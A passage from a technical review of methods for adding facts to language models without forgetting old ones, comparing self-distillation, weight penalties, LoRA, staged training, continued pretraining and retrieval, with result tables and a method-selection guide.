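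In these experiments, self-distillation prevented most of the forgetting. Held-out accuracy in the 1.5B model ended at 90.8%, about 2 points below its peak, compared with a drop of about 15 points with ordinary training. The self-distilled model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, close to the 94.6% learned with ordinary training. In the two larger models, self-distillation left held-out accuracy 2 to 3 points below that of a model trained only on known facts, while ordinary training left it 11 to 12 points below.

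The gain was even larger for facts that the 1.5B model had recalled only some of the time, where accuracy ended at about 58% instead of 43%. Self-distillation made no difference to weakly known facts.

When the teacher was the untouched base model, the student learned new facts slowly and lost more old ones, probably because the penalty also pulled it away from the answer format. Among teachers saved after the first epoch, later ones protected old facts less well. A stronger penalty (λ = 1.5) reduced forgetting, but the student needed many more epochs to learn the new facts.

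Running the teacher at each training step adds roughly a third to the computation, and keeping it loaded takes extra memory.

### Why penalties on the weights work less well

A more obvious way to keep a fine-tuned model close to the original is to restrict changes to its weights. Kaplan and colleagues tried four such methods on the same data, each at several strengths or sizes.

Weight decay shrinks all the weights towards zero during training. An L2 penalty instead pulls them towards their values in an earlier copy of the model. Elastic weight consolidation does the same but pulls harder on weights that matter more for earlier knowledge. Identifying those weights requires the pretraining data, which was not available, so the researchers used a sample of known facts instead. The fourth method was LoRA. The table shows the best result for each method.

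| Method | Held-out known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Weight decay | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| L2 penalty | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |

Making the penalties stronger did not close the gap. A much stronger version of elastic weight consolidation raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new facts. The researchers tried LoRA adapters only at ranks 16 and 64 (a higher rank adds more weights), and rank 16 did slightly worse, at 81.4%.

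The associative-memory model offers an explanation. Suppose the model changes its weights by the same amount to learn that Bergadena is in Greece as it does to learn that a random identifier is in Greece. If Bergadena's key has an overlap of 0.7 with Milan's and the identifier's key has an overlap of 0.05, learning about Bergadena changes Milan's score for Greece 14 times as much. A weight penalty depends only on the size of the weight change, so it is the same in both cases and can protect Milan's score only by limiting all learning.

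An output penalty directly penalises changes in the model's answers. Milan is not in the training data, but other known towns with similar keys are. If learning about Bergadena makes the model more likely to place those towns in Greece, its output probabilities move away from the teacher's and the penalty rises. Training to reduce the penalty should therefore protect Milan too, because its key resembles theirs.

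Kaplan and colleagues tested part of this explanation on 10,000 invented places whose names resemble real ones. They limited the penalty to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, or 0.05% of the vocabulary. Forgetting was about 3 points, the same as with the full penalty. When they used 76 random tokens instead, forgetting was about 10 points, no better than with ordinary training. The protection therefore comes from preserving the probabilities of plausible answers, which are the most likely to overtake the correct answer.

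### A small test on real instructions

Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B for five epochs on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses. They gave each method the raw data, without sorting it into known and unknown facts. To measure forgetting, they had a larger model write questions about facts in a held-out part of the data, then kept the 229 that the base model could answer reliably.

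They measured instruction-following with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares the trained model's answer with a reference answer. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model's answer, with ties counting as half.

| Training | Known facts after epoch 5 | Fall from the peak of 86.9 | AlpacaEval after epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | about 82 | – | 39.8 |
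| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.5 | 7.4 | 50.5 |
| Self-distillation | 85.2 | 1.7 | 52.3 |
| Attention only | 86.0 | 0.9 | 47.2 |

The methods rank in the same order as in the controlled experiment, but the falls of 7.4, 1.7 and 0.9 points amount to only 17, 4 and 2 questions. All three falls are measured from the highest score in any of the runs, and ordinary fine-tuning ended only about 2.6 points below its starting score. AlpacaEval used 200 instructions, too few to show whether models trained with either method follow instructions better or worse than those trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

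The test also shows a problem with early stopping. Ordinary fine-tuning itself reached that peak of 86.9% factual accuracy after the third epoch. Its score on AlpacaEval, which measures instruction-following, was highest after the fourth, when factual accuracy had already fallen to 80.3%. In this one run, a developer who stopped at the best AlpacaEval score would still have had most of the loss in factual accuracy.

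### Rewording surprising facts and undoing large updates

Sun and colleagues, who found that surprising new facts can surface in unrelated answers, tested two ways to prevent this. One, which they call a stepping stone, is to reword the text so that related words lead up to the surprising one. For example, one text gave the colour of a ripe banana as vermilion. The new version first described the banana as bright red-orange, which made "vermilion" less surprising when it appeared.

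The researchers applied stepping stones to the 48 texts that had caused the most priming. Priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma 2B and Llama 7B, and the models still learned the original statements. Some of this drop could be chance, because the researchers had picked the worst cases. But stepping stones also reduced priming more than plain rewording or adding the logical consequences of the text.

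Their other method is applied after training on the new text and undoes the largest 8% of the weight changes. In PaLM 2, priming fell by a median of 96%. The model could still reproduce most of what it had learned, and it predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Results were similar for Gemma and Llama.

This result is strange because researchers usually find that the largest changes are the ones worth keeping. When Sun and colleagues kept only the largest 15% of the changes, the model still knew the new text, but it also showed the priming. So the new fact seems to be recoverable from either part of the update, while most of the priming comes from the largest changes, and the researchers don't know why.

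Both methods are promising for a few corrections. But Sun and colleagues mostly added one text at a time, and when a model is trained on 5,000 catalogue entries, the largest weight changes may carry more of the new knowledge. They also measured the probability of one keyword, not how many old facts the model got wrong.

### Training in stages on partly known facts

Gekhman and colleagues got their best results from facts that the model recalled only some of the time, which they labelled MaybeKnown. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) built a two-stage method on this finding in *Gradual Learning*. They first fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on its MaybeKnown facts and then reclassified all the training facts. Some WeaklyKnown and Unknown facts had become MaybeKnown, although the model had not trained on them. In the second stage, they trained the model on all the facts that were now MaybeKnown, plus a random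 20% of the HighlyKnown facts in each epoch to limit forgetting.

Qwen2's test accuracy was 29.9% before training, 33.0% after the first stage and 33.8% after the second. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 31.6%, 39.2% and 39.6%. The number of training facts that Qwen2 answered reliably rose by about 15,500 in the first stage and by 19,300 over both stages, a 24% larger gain. Further rounds brought no improvement.

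The re-sorting is noisy. When Li and colleagues tested the untrained model twice, 5,285 facts moved up from the two lowest categories. After the first stage of training, 10,439 moved up, so about half of the apparent progress may be due to chance.

Staged training also does very little for new facts. Accuracy on Unknown test questions was 1.6% after the first stage and 2.2% after the second. The method is suited to improving recall of facts a model has already partly learned, and the sprayer catalogue isn't that kind of material.

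### How much LoRA can hold, and what it harms

In Kaplan and colleagues' comparison, LoRA only reduced the drop from 15 points to about 10, so it is not a safe way to add facts. Developers often choose it because it takes less memory and compute, and some expect that training so few weights will protect the rest of the model.

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, found much worse damage in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, with a fairly high learning rate, and trained the model on between 1 and 3,000 facts it didn't know. The model learned up to 500 facts almost perfectly. But after learning just ten, it could no longer answer 409 (15%) of the 2,732 questions it had always answered correctly before. After training on 500 new facts and 500 known ones, it could no longer answer 802 (29%) of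 them.

Before training, the model declined to answer 3,189 of 21,036 questions, or 15%. It declined 758 after learning one new fact and none after learning ten. After learning ten facts, it also answered "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times, far more often than it had given any answer before. This closely resembles the blind guess that Kang and colleagues described.

With 3,000 new facts, adding ten known facts for each new one reduced the share of questions on which the model got worse from 23.5% to 14.9%, but the model learned only 48% of the new facts instead of 98%. With 500 new facts, the same mixture made forgetting slightly worse. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiment, replaying old material also protected the model only partly.

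An adapter probably has enough capacity to store a small catalogue. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) estimates that a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model could store about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. If a catalogue lists 5,000 sprayers and each has one of eight plausible tank sizes, storing the sizes takes 3 bits per sprayer, or 15,000 bits in total.

Adapters can fall far short of such estimates. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, taught fictional phone numbers and false facts to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. With the training procedure fixed, every rank they tried had a limit beyond which accuracy dropped. Higher ranks had higher limits but stored less per added weight. Several small adapters could hold a 64,000-token phone book that a single large one could not, provided the system always picked the right adapter for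 each question. When the system chose by text similarity, splitting documents among adapters could work worse than using one.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* found that an adapter on the feed-forward layers stores at least 1.5 times as much information as one of equal size on the attention layers. This agrees with the freezing experiment, and it means that a developer who wants to teach style without facts should start with the attention layers. The study also found that supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much training-specific information as GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, at the same accuracy.

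### Continued pretraining

A firm could also use continued pretraining, which trains the model on plain text, such as manuals and product pages, instead of questions and answers. It uses the same next-token loss on the same weights, so there is little reason to expect it to be safer. Sun and colleagues saw the same priming whether they mixed their texts into Wikipedia articles or instruction data. The new biographies that damaged the small model in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment were also plain text.

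The main advantage of training on text is that it can state each fact in many ways, which helped Qwen3-4B retain the invented facts it was taught in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment. Plain documents alone don't provide this variety. Back and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on recent research papers and tested the model with questions about them. Its average score was 3.2 after training on the original text, 5.9 after training on questions and answers generated from the papers, and 6.8 after training on both along with summaries and rewrites.

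By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations for a billion tokens, or a little over 30 hours on one modern data-centre processor. The sprayer catalogue, even with 24 wordings of every entry, might come to 4 million tokens and take less than ten minutes. For a small firm, writing good variants and testing the model for damage would cost far more than the computing.

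### Retrieval

Retrieval supplies new facts without changing the model's weights. A search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from them. Because there is no training, the model can't forget facts it already knew, such as capital cities. Sun and colleagues found that a surprising text caused much less priming when it was put in the prompt than when the model was trained on it. Priming here means that the text affects the model's answers in unrelated contexts. Retrieval also makes updates easier. If a product's tank size changes, a firm can edit a page instead of retraining the model.

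Back and colleagues compared retrieval to LoRA on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The table shows percentage accuracy; guessing would score about 25%.

| Source of knowledge | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 26.4 | 32.0 | 26.1 |
| One LoRA adapter | 29.9 | 33.2 | 42.4 | 44.1 |
| Retrieved passages | 26.1 | 43.4 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
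| Whole text in the prompt | 26.0 | 46.8 | 70.2 | 72.9 |

With the 8-billion-parameter models, retrieval scored about 20 points higher than LoRA. The 1-billion-parameter model was close to chance with every method, so it probably couldn't use the passages. When the prompt already contained the whole text, adding adapters to the model raised Qwen3 8B's score from 72.9% to 76.3% at best and did not help Llama 3.1 8B.

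Retrieval requires a search system, and the model has to read the retrieved passages for every question. Back and colleagues timed 30 questions about one document on Llama 3.1 8B and found that answering was faster with adapters because the prompts were short. Training the adapters takes additional computation, which is worthwhile only if people ask about the same material many times.

Pletenev and colleagues cite evidence that retrieving closely related but irrelevant passages misleads models. For example, a page about the Corvane 300 could mislead a model asked about the Corvane 900. Retrieval also doesn't guarantee that a model will decline to answer when the passages lack the answer, as Thakur and colleagues' Minecraft test showed.

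For the sprayer firm, retrieval is still the best place to start. The firm could keep the tank sizes in a searchable catalogue and fine-tune only for tone, with most of the weights frozen. Self-distillation makes more sense if the model has to work without search, for example on a device in a field with no internet connection.

### Choosing a method

To evaluate any method, a developer needs test results from before training. The same prompts should be used before and after, and they should include questions that the model answers reliably and questions about things that do not exist. The developer should also record the model's confidence in its answers both times. In the fourth column, "forgetting only" marks methods that researchers tested for factual forgetting but not for calibration or abstention.

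| Aim | Method | Evidence | Calibration and abstention | Measure before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teach one format or task | Early stopping | Little harm to PaLM 2-S, but Llama models lost accuracy within one epoch | Calibration can be best before accuracy peaks; abstention not tested | Known facts and held-out loss, several times per epoch |
| Teach a format, with a base model that can be tested on every fact | Filtering out unknown facts | Prevented most late forgetting in PaLM 2-S | More known facts made calibration worse; abstention not tested | Known facts; calibration error |
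| Teach many tasks but no new facts | Freezing most weights | Kaplan and colleagues: 93% of known facts kept, against 78% | Forgetting only | Known facts; whether the model learns unknown training facts |
| Teach new facts without a search system | Self-distillation | Kaplan and colleagues: about 2 points lost, against 15 | Forgetting only | New facts in new wordings; similar old facts; confidence in both |
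| Train cheaply | LoRA | Kaplan and colleagues: about 10 points lost, against 15 | Pletenev and colleagues: refusals fell from 15% to almost none; calibration no better than with full fine-tuning | Known facts; refusals; answers that recur too often |
| Add a few surprising facts | Stepping stones, or undoing the largest updates | Sun and colleagues: priming down by 50–96% | Neither tested; priming only | The new answer's probability in unrelated questions |
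| Improve recall of half-known facts | Training in two stages | Li and colleagues: gains of under 1 point from the second stage | Forgetting only | Each category of fact, sorted twice to estimate chance |
| Write long answers with fewer false claims | Rewriting training responses to fit what the model knows | Far fewer false claims in biographies from Qwen 3 4B, but fewer true ones | More abstention, some of it unwarranted; calibration not tested | True and false claims per answer; wrongful refusals |
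| Restore a chat model's refusals | Neuron restoration | Better separation of real from invented concepts in Llama 3.1 8B | Abstention improved, with many wrongful refusals; calibration not tested | Refusals of answerable and unanswerable questions |
| Supply exact or changing facts | Retrieval | Back and colleagues: about 64% right, against 42–44% with LoRA | Abstention varies widely between models; calibration not tested | Questions that the documents do not answer |
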